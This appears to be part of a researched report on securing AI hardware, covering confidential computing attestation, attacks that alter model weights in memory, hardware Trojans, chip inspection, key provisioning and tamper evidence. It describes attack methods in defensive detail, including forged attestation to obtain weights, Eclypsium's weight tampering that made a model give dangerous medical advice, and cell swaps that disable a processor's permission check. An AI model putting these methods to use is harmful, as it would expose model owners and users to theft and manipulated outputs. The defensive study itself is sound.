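*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a server with Intel TDX and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. Running a well-configured model lost about 1 to 3 percent of throughput. Standard software that sent many small commands to the GPU lost 30 to 40 percent, because encryption adds a fixed overhead to each command. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent, all of it from encrypting the traffic between them. These losses are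 low enough that speed is no longer a good reason to leave the protection off for inference. The study assumed the security guarantees hold and did not test them.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, extends the encryption to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the NVLink connections between them. This removes many places where an insider could attach a probe and read data moving around the rack.

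Encrypting the link doesn't prevent the borrowed-report attack, because encryption protects against someone in the middle and this attacker is at one end, posing as the CVM. A fully encrypted rack could supply a genuine GPU report for work that runs on an unprotected server elsewhere. With Blackwell, the customer still checks a TDX report and a GPU report, and TEE.fail can forge the TDX report.

Encrypting "every bus" is also a weaker assurance than it sounds, because Intel's memory bus was encrypted when the researchers read a signing key from it. A customer would need to know whether the rack's processors encrypt memory deterministically and whether they check its freshness.

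With Vera Rubin, the customer has to trust NVIDIA's own Vera processor instead of an Intel or AMD one, so the published attacks on those companies' chips do not carry over directly. Because NVIDIA makes both the processor and the GPU, it should also be easier to have them authenticate each other before either accepts any work. But the customer would still rely on a secret in the processor, and an attacker who extracted it could impersonate the processor when authenticating to the GPU.

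### What a binding could achieve

One way to connect the two reports would be for the GPU to sign the public key of whoever opened its encrypted session. The customer could then check that the same key appears in the processor's report. An attacker could no longer fool the customer with a report from a GPU that was serving somebody else, and would instead need a live session with a genuine GPU, under a key they controlled.

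Getting such a session may not be difficult, since the attacker can buy or rent a GPU. The GPU's report would correctly show a session with the attacker's key, and the forged processor report would attribute that key to an approved CVM. The weights would then go to the attacker. Putting the GPU's identity in the processor's report instead has the same weakness, because a forger can name any GPU in that report.

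| Measure | Someone taps a link | Attacker borrows a GPU report | Fake loader asks for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt PCIe and NVLink | Protects the data | No help | No help |
| New random number for each GPU report | No help | Blocks old reports only | No help |
| GPU signs the key used for its session | No help | Attacker needs their own session with a genuine GPU | No help |
| Accept only listed processors | No help | Blocks keys stolen from other processors | Blocks keys stolen from other processors |

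A binding would still be useful because it would make it harder to claim the use of GPUs that were busy elsewhere, which matters if a regulator is counting chips. A short list of approved processors does more to protect weights, though it does not help against attacks like BadRAM.

Customers also have to check the evidence properly. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84 percent of respondents had difficulty validating attestation. Requiring customers to match two reports from different manufacturers adds another step they can get wrong.

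### Changing a model's answers while it runs

An attacker may prefer to alter a model rather than steal it. In an October 2026 demonstration, the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, changed a model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA system while the model was in use. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post by Eclypsium, describes the attack.

*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the attack works only if certain security settings are off and the attacker controls either the baseboard management controller or the data processing unit, a network device with its own processor. From the data processing unit, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory without physical access to the machine.

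In one test, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Altering the model took less than a minute and users had no sign of it, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium also warns of less visible effects, such as an attacker biasing a coding model towards choosing unsafe software components or weakening certificate checks.

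According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this route. Eclypsium responded, according to Kalaycı, that the protections work only as well as operators configure and use them. The two positions are compatible. The demonstration shows what can happen on a badly configured server, but not how many AI servers are configured that way. Two outside hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

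An attestation report would probably not have recorded the change, because the weights usually arrive after launch and neither the processor's report nor the GPU's covers them. A loader can hash the weights as it reads them, but Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes changes made after the normal checks. These leave an "integrity gap" between what the operator verified and what is running.

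Attestation could still have helped before the attack began. With confidential computing on, network devices cannot read or write a CVM's private memory, and the GPU's firewall keeps the host out of the GPU's protected region. A key server that required both protections would not have sent the weights to a server without them. This safeguard again depends on the processor. BreakFAST turns off the protection against attached devices on vulnerable AMD machines. A compromised network device might then be able to change the weights in the CVM before they reach the GPU, and both attestation reports could still pass.

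## Tampering during design and manufacture, and inspection of finished chips

The attacks described so far start with a processor or GPU that left the factory as its maker intended. Someone who helps design or make a chip can also plant a weakness in it, and attestation does not detect this. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture.

To find tampering in a finished chip, an inspector usually needs to compare the chip with a golden reference, which is a design or physical chip that the inspector trusts to be free of tampering. Getting a trustworthy reference is often harder than making the comparison.

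### From purchased blocks to a packaged chip

Chip companies rarely design everything themselves. In *The Die is Cast*, Levine (2020) describes how they license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms and combine them with their own. Engineers write the design as code that sets out how data moves and what logic acts on it. Design software translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which gives the exact shapes for every layer of the chip. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) notes that companies in a hurry may hire outside firms to produce the layout or add the circuits used for testing.

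The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry or a contractor turns it into masks, which work like stencils for printing each layer onto a silicon wafer. The foundry also implants small amounts of other elements, called dopants, which determine how each transistor conducts. It then adds metal wiring on top, in more than 20 layers on some chips. After testing and cutting the wafer, the foundry sends the individual chips away for packaging and more tests. As many as ten parties may handle a chip during these last steps, according to *ZTEE*, an article by Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain.

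| Step | Who could alter it | Possible harm to a root of trust | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased blocks | The vendor or one of its staff | Predictable random numbers, or a hidden way to read keys | Every chip that includes the block, from any company |
| Design software | The software supplier, or an intruder | Extra logic added during translation | Every chip designed with the altered software |
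| Layout and test circuits | The chip company's engineers, or an outside design firm | A test connection that still reads secrets after it should have closed | Every chip of that model |
| Masks | The mask maker, the foundry, or someone who intercepts the layout file | A replaced gate that makes a security check always pass | Every chip printed with those masks |
| Wafer processing | Foundry staff who control the equipment | Transistors that are always on or off | The wafers processed that way |
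| Packaging | The assembly firm | A second chip inside the package, or a substitute for the real one | A batch, or only selected chips |

An attacker can affect the most chips by tampering with a popular purchased block, since Levine reports that the leading vendors' blocks can end up in tens of billions of chips a year. Tampering late in the process affects fewer chips but lets the attacker choose them more easily, for example by altering only a batch meant for one customer.

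*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, scores the danger from different groups of insiders. A Trojan gets the maximum score of 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines the blocks, work together. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. A designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that tests will almost never hit, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout.

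*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) explains why adding a Trojan's circuitry to a chip is difficult. The attacker needs a large enough gap in the layout, and moving other circuits to make one can disrupt the chip's timing, break the foundry's own rules or delay a production run that normally takes about three months. Any of these could expose the Trojan.

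Rekhi and colleagues intend their scores only as a ranking, not as measurements of risk. The ranking also depends on the manufacturer having to add circuitry, which some Trojans don't require.

### Weakening a random number generator

In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson described such a Trojan in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*. They showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors could make parts of a circuit always output the same value, without changing the wires or the outlines of the transistors. In one of their targets, a design based on the random number generator in Intel's processors, the Trojan fixed most of the bits that should have been unpredictable.

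A Trojan that weakens a chip's random number generator could expose an attestation key in the same way as TEE.fail, by revealing k, the secret number used to make each ECDSA signature. If the generator should have 128 unpredictable bits and the Trojan leaves only 32, there are about 4.3 billion possible values of k. The attacker can try each one and see which produces the number r in a published signature. At a million tries a second, this takes at most 72 minutes. With all 128 bits, the same search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

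Statistical tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. The generator scrambles its internal values with AES before releasing them, so the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know which bits the Trojan fixed.

The chip's built-in self-test (BIST) can also miss a hardware Trojan. The test compresses its results into a short check value and compares that with the expected value. Wrong results occasionally produce the expected value, and an attacker can search for a Trojan that makes this happen. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) proposes ways to prevent this.

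### Checking the design

Before manufacture, engineers can examine the design on a computer, where every signal is visible. Software can prove that the netlist does what the original code specifies, and *Defense-in-Depth* includes this check in the usual design process. This check should catch a change made by compromised design software, as long as the checking software is not also compromised. But if a Trojan is already in the code, the netlist will pass because it matches the code.

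Purchased blocks are especially hard to check because, as Levine points out, the buyer has no golden version to compare them with. Engineers can instead look for unexpected signals and for parts that stay idle during normal tests, as a Trojan with a rare trigger would. Plenty of legitimate circuitry is also rarely used, so engineers still have to work out what each suspicious part is for.

Language models can now do some of this work. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated workflow to examine the module that receives configuration requests in NVIDIA's open-source Deep Learning Accelerator. The workflow identified what needed protection, wrote a threat model and produced tests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 requests and passed 30 of them to internal units without checking whether the sender had permission. The other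 request used an address that belonged to no unit.

Hasan and colleagues do not call this a vulnerability in finished products, because another part of the chip may block unauthorised senders first. Their result shows that an outsider with the design files can find a missing protection quite efficiently, but it does not show whether someone left the protection out deliberately. Outsiders cannot repeat this analysis on an H100, because NVIDIA does not publish its design.

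### Testing a working chip

Manufacturers test every chip for faults by sending in patterns of signals and comparing the results with a simulation of the design. These tests can reveal a Trojan that breaks one of the chip's intended functions. According to Levine, they do not work well against added functions, because testers have no information about the extra logic and so cannot design patterns to test it. If a Trojan is triggered only by one particular 64-bit value, trying every possible value at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

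Testers can also measure the chip's power use and timing. Extra circuitry uses some power even while it waits, so an altered chip may have a slightly different side-channel fingerprint from a golden one. But unaltered chips also differ slightly because of manufacturing variations, which can mask a small Trojan. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* puts the detection limit at Trojans between a thousand and ten thousand times smaller than the original design. Even at the better figure, a Trojan with a million transistors could go undetected on a chip with ten billion. A dopant change to a few existing transistors is far below this limit.

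Designers can add circuits dedicated to detecting tampering, but a malicious foundry can alter those too. Customers who buy a finished chip have even fewer options, since they normally have neither the design nor a golden chip (a trusted reference) to compare it with. *COVERT* (2026) is meant for this situation and uses statistical methods to activate events inside off-the-shelf hardware that might trigger a hidden Trojan.

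### Monitoring inside the factory

Chip factories keep detailed records of each processing step, because a small drift in one of them can ruin a batch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes systems that collect an identifier for each device and link it to manufacturing data. If investigators found an unexplained change of mask or process settings, they could then use this data to identify the affected chips.

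Cryptography can make the records harder to alter afterwards. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance*, an industry association's summary of a talk by Jayanna of AMD, recommends independent audits, along with signatures and hashes that bind the design files, manufacturing data and finished silicon. The summary's claim that this prevents Trojan insertion is too strong. A signature on the layout file would let the foundry detect changes made to the file in transit. It can't show that the silicon matches the file, and a dishonest foundry can sign a false record.

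*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes much closer supervision for chips that would enforce agreements between countries. Manufacturing equipment might be locked to the approved design unless an international representative authorised another. Representatives and security cameras would monitor production, the finished chips would go to randomly assigned test sites, and inspectors would fully image a random sample.

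An attacker would have to compromise several machines without the overseers noticing, and then rig the random assignment so that the altered chips went to a test site the attacker controlled. Even then, imaging the final sample might expose an altered chip, unless the alteration did not show up in the images. These obstacles would be formidable, but the scheme requires a factory willing to admit foreign inspectors, and overseers who understand the equipment well enough to notice a change to its settings.

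### Comparing the silicon with the layout

The most direct check is to look at the circuit. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the main options. X-rays could in theory let an inspector examine every chip without damaging it, but the sharpest images have so far required a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. Infrared light passes through silicon and needs much simpler equipment. The engineer Andrew Huang has used it to look inside packaged chips, though *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips* says his images are not sharp enough to check individual cells. Cells are small ready-made circuits, such as single logic gates, and a chip contains at least hundreds of thousands of them.

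Electron microscopes can show individual cells, but the inspector first has to grind and etch the chip away.

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical tests | Wrong results, for the inputs tried | Low, and already routine | Yes |
| Power and timing measurements | Trojans down to about a ten-thousandth of the design's size | Low | Yes |
| Infrared imaging | Larger structures, but not single cells | Low compared with electron microscopy | Yes |
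| Synchrotron X-ray imaging | Details at the scale of nanometres | Needs a particle accelerator | Yes, in principle |
| Electron microscopy from the back | Single cells and their connections | Expensive equipment and days of work for each sample | No |
| Electron microscopy that also shows dopants | Some dopant changes as well | Higher, and difficult across a whole chip | No |

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues publicly tested microscope inspection in 2023 on chips from four manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Moos had designed the chips, so the researchers had the layout files as well as the finished chips.

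The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that Moos changed the layout files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch as when a foundry departs from the layout. For each chip, the Red Team made ten changes at random positions. Four imitated adding logic cells where the original design had only filler, and six imitated replacing one cell with another.

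The Blue Team did not know where the changes were or what they looked like. It removed silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, took thousands of microscope images and stitched them together. The 65-nanometre chip alone required 4,225 images. Software then matched each cell with its place in the layout. To find added cells, it checked places that should contain only filler for vias, the small metal plugs that connect a cell to the wiring. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another that had the same label.

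| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The Blue Team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough to check by hand. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single hair can cover a whole row of cells.

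This is an impressive result for a university laboratory, but the chips were tiny. The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was less than one square millimetre. The largest AI processors cover about 800 square millimetres, so at the same rate a single microscope would need more than three years to image one. These processors also have much smaller features, which would require finer images.

Faster and sharper equipment exists. Flashbots puts the price of an advanced electron microscope in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Steffen Becker, one of the Bochum researchers, told the trade fair COMPAMED that a better one for this work would cost millions. An inspector could save time by imaging only the root of trust and the memory encryption engine, but a Trojan elsewhere on the chip might still be able to reach their data.

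### Swapped cells that look identical

The Red Team chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose ones that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues went back to the published images to find out how well such an attacker could do. They reduced each type of cell to the pattern of its vias, combining 50 examples to remove noise from the images. They then compared pairs of cells that had the same width but did different jobs:

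similarity = matching vias / all vias in the two cells

A score of 1 means that the two cells cannot be told apart by their vias. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with a score of 1, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each. The 65-nanometre chip had none, though its most similar pairs scored 0.97.

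Most of the closest pairs were cells with opposite outputs. An inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged. On the 28-nanometre chip, some inverters and buffers had the same pattern of vias. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions". A single person with access to the files at the foundry could swap one for the other, which would reverse a signal without adding circuitry or moving a wire.

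To show the danger, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor core that the OpenTitan project uses in its root of trust. Two swaps in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, were enough to make the core's permission check always return "allowed". Any program could then read memory reserved for the most trusted software, including its keys, and bypass secure boot. The researchers tested the altered designs in simulation and never manufactured them.

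Their Trojan is always on, so a test that attempts a forbidden action would expose it. A version activated by a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

Dorschel and colleagues also improved the detection method. Their version found all 24 cells that the Red Team had replaced, including the three that the original Blue Team had missed, so better analysis can partly compensate for the difficulty of small features. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. The two methods fail in different ways, and the researchers suggest using them together.

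Neither method can reliably detect a swap between two cells with identical vias, and a sharper image of the same layer would not help much. Dorschel and colleagues expect newer chip generations to have more of these pairs. That is plausible, since tighter designs tend to be more regular, but the team had only one 28-nanometre cell library to judge from.

Designers can counter this substitution by telling their design software to avoid cells whose opposite looks the same. An attacker can still put one of those cells into the chip, but it will no longer look like the cell it replaces. For the 28-nanometre chip, excluding nine types of cell increased the design's area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. Anyone designing a root of trust should probably do this whether or not they plan to inspect the finished chips.

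Dopant Trojans have no equally simple remedy, because they leave the right cell in the right place with the right vias. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Sugawara and colleagues that makes dopant differences visible under an electron microscope. They expect it to be costly and difficult to use evenly across a whole chip, and they excluded such attacks from their study. The 2015 paper on countermeasures described detection as possible in theory but extremely difficult for large, modern designs. It cited an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. If an inspector finds no mismatch in ordinary microscope images, they can be fairly confident that nobody added cells, but someone may still have changed the dopants.

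### Layered checks by neutral verifiers

Each check has a gap that another can partly cover. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the field and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral third parties would do the verification, and companies would share data with them using methods that protect the companies' secrets. The paper's aim is a system that even rival countries could use to support agreements about AI.

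Dorschel and colleagues suggest an order of priority for the layers. Controls on access to the layout files come first, along with signatures and logs of every change. Avoiding confusable cells is a one-time step that is affordable for every important design. Electrical and power tests are cheap enough for routine use. Destructive imaging comes next, followed by dopant-sensitive imaging only where the stakes justify it. A server processor's root of trust would be a strong candidate for the most expensive layers.

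The tiered approach makes sense because nobody can afford to examine every chip this way, but companies may not cooperate. Foundries treat the details of their cells as trade secrets, and their confidentiality agreements prevent customers from publishing layouts. The Common Criteria, a standard used to evaluate most secure hardware, also gives credit for keeping a design secret. According to Flashbots, the most advanced process with openly available design files is a 130-nanometre one, while the leading factories are at about 2 nanometres. Making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much.

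A neutral verifier could inspect the files under a confidentiality agreement, though customers would then have to trust the verifier. A foundry might also be able to support a check for added or swapped cells without handing over the internal design of each cell. The Bochum researchers published reduced layout files with the cell names disguised, and Dorschel and colleagues could still run their whole analysis from these files and the images.

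The golden reference may itself be corrupt. Puschner and colleagues assumed that every step except manufacture and transport was free of Trojans. If a designer or block vendor has put a Trojan into the layout, the finished chip will match the layout and pass inspection. Flashbots raises the same problem for comparisons between chips, which cannot reveal a Trojan that all the chips contain. To rule this out, a verifier would have to trace the design from readable code through netlist and layout to silicon. This matters a great deal for confidential computing, where the customer may worry about the chip company, and Rekhi and colleagues rank the designer as the most dangerous insider.

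Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so even after a perfect inspection, the customer uses a different chip from the one inspected. If the Trojan is in the masks, every chip printed with them should contain it, and inspecting one chip well may be enough to find it. If someone altered only one batch, or only the packages going to a particular customer, finding the change depends on how the inspector chose the sample and how many chips it included. A manufacturer who picks the samples can supply clean ones.

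*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum, outlines a possible procedure. The manufacturer would first register every chip in a batch on a public ledger, and an unpredictable random number would then determine which ones to inspect. The organisers could also secretly include chips they had deliberately altered, to test the inspectors.

The outline leaves some problems unsolved. An inspector might falsely accuse a manufacturer after destroying the evidence. It is also hard to prove which chip the inspector destroyed, because grinding a chip away destroys the secret that identifies it.

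## Identity, custody and tamper evidence from factory to installation

Even a chip with a flawless circuit needs a secret to sign attestation reports. Before the chip reaches its owner, an attacker could copy that secret, or leave the chip untouched and alter the machine around it. A buyer can find many such alterations by inspecting the machine on arrival. A copied secret is harder to detect because copying it may not change the machine.

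### How a chip gets its secret

Key provisioning means giving a chip its secret and certifying the matching public key. Richardson (2025), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, distinguishes three methods by where the secret comes from. Each exposes it to different people:

| Source of the secret | Who could copy it |
|---|---|
| A factory system generates it and loads it into the chip | Anyone with access to that system, its backups or its connection to the chip |
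| The chip maker and the factory derive it from something they already share | Anyone who obtains the shared secret, possibly for many chips at once |
| The chip generates it internally | Anyone who can read it out of the chip, or who has weakened its random number generator |

Flashbots calls the first method key injection and rules it out for its own purposes because whoever generates the key can keep a copy. Its example is the provisioning secret in Intel's SGX processors. Intel keeps a copy of this secret, as described earlier, so its customers depend on the security of both Intel's records and their own servers.

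If the chip generates the secret from electrical noise, no outside system needs to have it. Flashbots suggests building the storage so that only the random number generator is wired to write to it. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor inside its chips, generates its own secret and keeps it in fuses. The remaining danger is that someone reads the secret out, perhaps through a connection the factory uses for testing.

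Factories need that kind of access to load software and to test and repair machines. In the typical process that Richardson describes, workers solder the parts to a board and connect it to a test rig, which loads temporary software. That software may also set up the chip's private storage. The factory then erases the temporary software and installs the real start-up code. It seals the machine late in the process because a sealed machine is difficult to test or repair. The boards may also travel to another country before testing begins. The secret can therefore exist while the machine is still open.

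Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google and Microsoft have committed to using in data centre chips. It scrambles the stored secret, so someone who copies the scrambled value in the factory also needs a key built into the chip's logic to recover the secret. CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that publishes the design, lists this key as a defence against malicious manufacturing. But a class of chips shares the same key, so extracting it once would weaken the protection for all of them, much as AMD's shared key weakened protection on Milan.

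The specification warns that eavesdroppers could steal the secret during manufacture, but it treats the factory's operational security as out of scope. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* also doesn't cover how to secure the provisioning systems to certification standards. Buyers can learn very little from inspecting an open design about who was present when the factory set up their particular chip.

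### Keys from manufacturing variation

If a chip uses a physical unclonable function (PUF) instead of fuses, the factory has no key to load. A common type of PUF uses ordinary on-chip memory. At power-on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight mismatches between its transistors make most cells settle at the same value every time. Ageing and changes in temperature or voltage can flip some of the bits (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026, *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*). A signing key derived from these bits is useless if even one is wrong, so the chip has to correct the errors.

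It prepares for this during enrolment, the first time it reads the cells. One simple method is to choose a random key, write each of its bits several times, and store the difference between that pattern and the cells:

helper data = repeated key bits ⊕ cell values

At a later start-up, the chip combines the new cell values with the stored helper data and takes a majority vote in each group. Here is a three-bit key with three cells for each bit:

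| | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key bits written three times | 111 | 000 | 111 |
| Cells at enrolment | 101 | 110 | 010 |
| Helper data | 010 | 110 | 101 |
| Cells at a later start-up | 100 | 110 | 011 |
| Later cells ⊕ helper data | 110 | 000 | 110 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two cells changed, but the chip still recovered the key. The helper data can sit in ordinary memory. In the first group, someone who reads 010 knows that the cells were either 101 (a key bit of 1) or 010 (a key bit of 0), but can't tell which if cells are equally likely to start at either value.

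Three copies would not be enough in practice. If each cell had a 10 percent chance of flipping, each key bit would still be wrong 2.8 percent of the time after the vote, and a 256-bit key would be correct in fewer than one start-up in a thousand. Real designs need stronger error-correcting codes and more cells.

Once the key is stable, the chip calculates the matching public key and exports only that. The factory certifies it, and enrolment is complete.

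#### Modelling attacks

With some PUFs, the verifier sends the chip a number, called a challenge, and the chip's physical quirks determine the response. At enrolment, the maker records a large set of challenges and responses, and later checks the chip by repeating a few of the challenges and comparing the responses. Specialists call these strong PUFs because they accept a huge number of challenges.

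The name is misleading, because all those responses come from a limited number of physical differences. An attacker who collects enough challenges and responses can train a machine-learning model to predict the rest, and so imitate the chip without copying its circuit. Bellemare reports that strong PUFs have suffered several such attacks and that nobody has yet shown them to be secure. The memory-cell design above is a "weak" PUF, with very few challenges and a response that should never leave the chip, so an attacker has nothing to train a model on. Companies already use weak PUFs widely.

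#### What a PUF cannot undo

Even a PUF has to be enrolled. If a test connection can export the cell values, whoever controls the test rig can copy them and calculate the key as easily as the chip can.

That kind of theft is permanent, because enrolling the chip again with a new random key does not shut the thief out. The cells have barely changed, so a thief who has the old values can combine them with the new helper data, correct the few errors, and obtain the new key. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep the helper data secret too, which defeats much of the purpose of the design.

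Flashbots considers combining a PUF with an on-chip random number generator the most promising approach. An attacker would need the secrets from both. If the chip generated the random secret only after reaching its operator or an independent inspector, nobody who handled it earlier could have copied that secret.

### A genuine chip in an altered machine

A valid signature from a chip's key shows that the signer has the key, which at best establishes that a particular chip is present. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi point out that a device with authentic chips can still have other parts that someone has modified or replaced. For example, the processor was genuine in every memory attack described in earlier sections. A PUF in that processor would have produced the right key even with an interposer a few centimetres away.

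Fortune (2016) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Apple had long suspected unknown parties of intercepting its servers during shipping and adding chips and firmware. The report relied on one unnamed source and described a suspicion, so it is weak evidence that this happened to Apple. Checking chip identity alone would not detect this kind of tampering.

An inspector has to examine the board to find added or replaced parts. Mosavirik compares the available tools. A camera can check the visible layout and the outsides of the components, while X-ray tomography can show wiring on the board's inner layers. Electrical measurements can reveal changes in impedance, timing or power use, and thermal measurements can pick up unexpected heat. As with chips, the inspector needs a trusted reference, but a board's features are large enough that checking every machine is realistic.

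### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance aims to make physical interference difficult, tamper evidence aims to make it leave a trace, and tamper response aims to react while it is happening.

A hardened package is an example of tamper resistance. Richardson mentions mounting a circuit board in a case filled with resin. Removing the resin takes time and may break the board, though a patient attacker with spare boards can practise. Resin also makes legitimate repairs nearly impossible, which is a serious drawback for an expensive AI server.

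A tamper-evident seal doesn't have to be strong, but opening the case should change it irreversibly. Distrust's *Tamper Evidence Methods*, a practitioners' guide, warns that several common methods only appear to do this, including tamper-evident tape and badly applied glitter. An attacker can defeat a seal by opening it without leaving a visible mark or by replacing it with a convincing copy. Even an unskilled attacker can succeed if the inspector at the receiving end only checks that a seal is present. The inspector needs a record of that individual seal, sent separately from the machine.

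Tamper response requires sensors and usually a power source. Some hardware security modules, the devices that banks and certificate authorities use to guard their keys, surround the circuit with a mesh of fine wires and keep the keys in battery-powered memory. If someone cuts the mesh, the device erases the keys. Tropic Square's *Device Integrity with TROPIC01* describes a security chip with sensors for voltage glitches, lasers, electromagnetic interference and temperature changes. The company says the chip locks down when the sensors detect an attack.

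An enclosure that erases keys is the best protection against secrets being copied, because it destroys the secret before a thief can reach it. Adding one to an existing server helps less, because the processor's root secret is stored in fuses, which keep their contents without power. The enclosure could erase the workload keys and any secrets in ordinary memory, but a thief could still try to extract the root secret and use it to forge attestation reports. A sensitive enclosure could also wipe a healthy machine that was handled roughly in delivery.

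### Records from the factory to the rack

Chain of custody is a checkable record of who held a chip, and under what protection, at every moment from a given point onward. The industry has only parts of such a record. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff from Google and Microsoft argued at a January 2026 workshop that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone. The semiconductor companies that NIST (2026) consulted chose traceability as their top goal, both for the coming year and for 2028 to 2029.

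Checks on finished computers are more developed. NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) demonstrated how an organisation can verify that the internal components and firmware of the computers it buys are genuine and unaltered. One tool is a platform certificate, a signed list of a computer's components that the manufacturer ties to a security chip inside that computer. When the computer arrives, software lists the components it finds and compares them with the certificate.

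The list must be updated after every legitimate change. AHEAD, which assembles systems for customers, uses Dell's version of this check to confirm that a server matches its original factory build plus the changes AHEAD was authorised to make. If a repair shop replaced a network card without updating the list, a server that nobody had tampered with would fail the check, and staff who see many such failures may start accepting servers that fail.

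An inventory also depends on what the components report about themselves. A passive interposer has no serial number and doesn't respond to software queries, so the inventory can match even with an interposer in place. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data centre hardware, proposes an automated way for a server to verify each component, including whether a network adapter still has its maker's firmware. But CHIPS Alliance cautions that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate root-of-trust chip on the board by putting an interposer on its connections. It regards a root of trust inside the processor as much harder to defeat.

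Registries connect these records to attestation. Usually, a chip's certificate is valid because the maker signed it. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes an alternative in which the chip signs its own certificate and the verifier looks it up in a registry of known devices. This lets the maker revoke chips more selectively and replace certificates in the field. A registry can show that a public key belongs to a chip the maker produced, but not how many people have the private key.

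### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The most detailed public account of these measures working together comes from Apple. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, originally on servers built around Apple's own chips. The threat model in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* includes an attacker with physical access who can defeat some of the hardware's protections, while Intel and AMD exclude such an attacker from theirs.

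Apple describes the following sequence:

1. At the factory, it makes an inventory of each server's components and photographs them at high resolution.
2. It seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams revalidate it by cross-checking data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
4. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on the secret in its Secure Enclave. Users' devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid certificate.

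EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) gives more detail on the last two steps. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part in each certificate ceremony, which may cover thousands of servers. A software toolkit runs five checks on every server, and Apple confirms that the offline devices that sign certificates have not issued any outside a ceremony. The stated aim is to establish that each server arrived exactly as it left the factory and that the hardware has had an appropriate chain of custody throughout its life.

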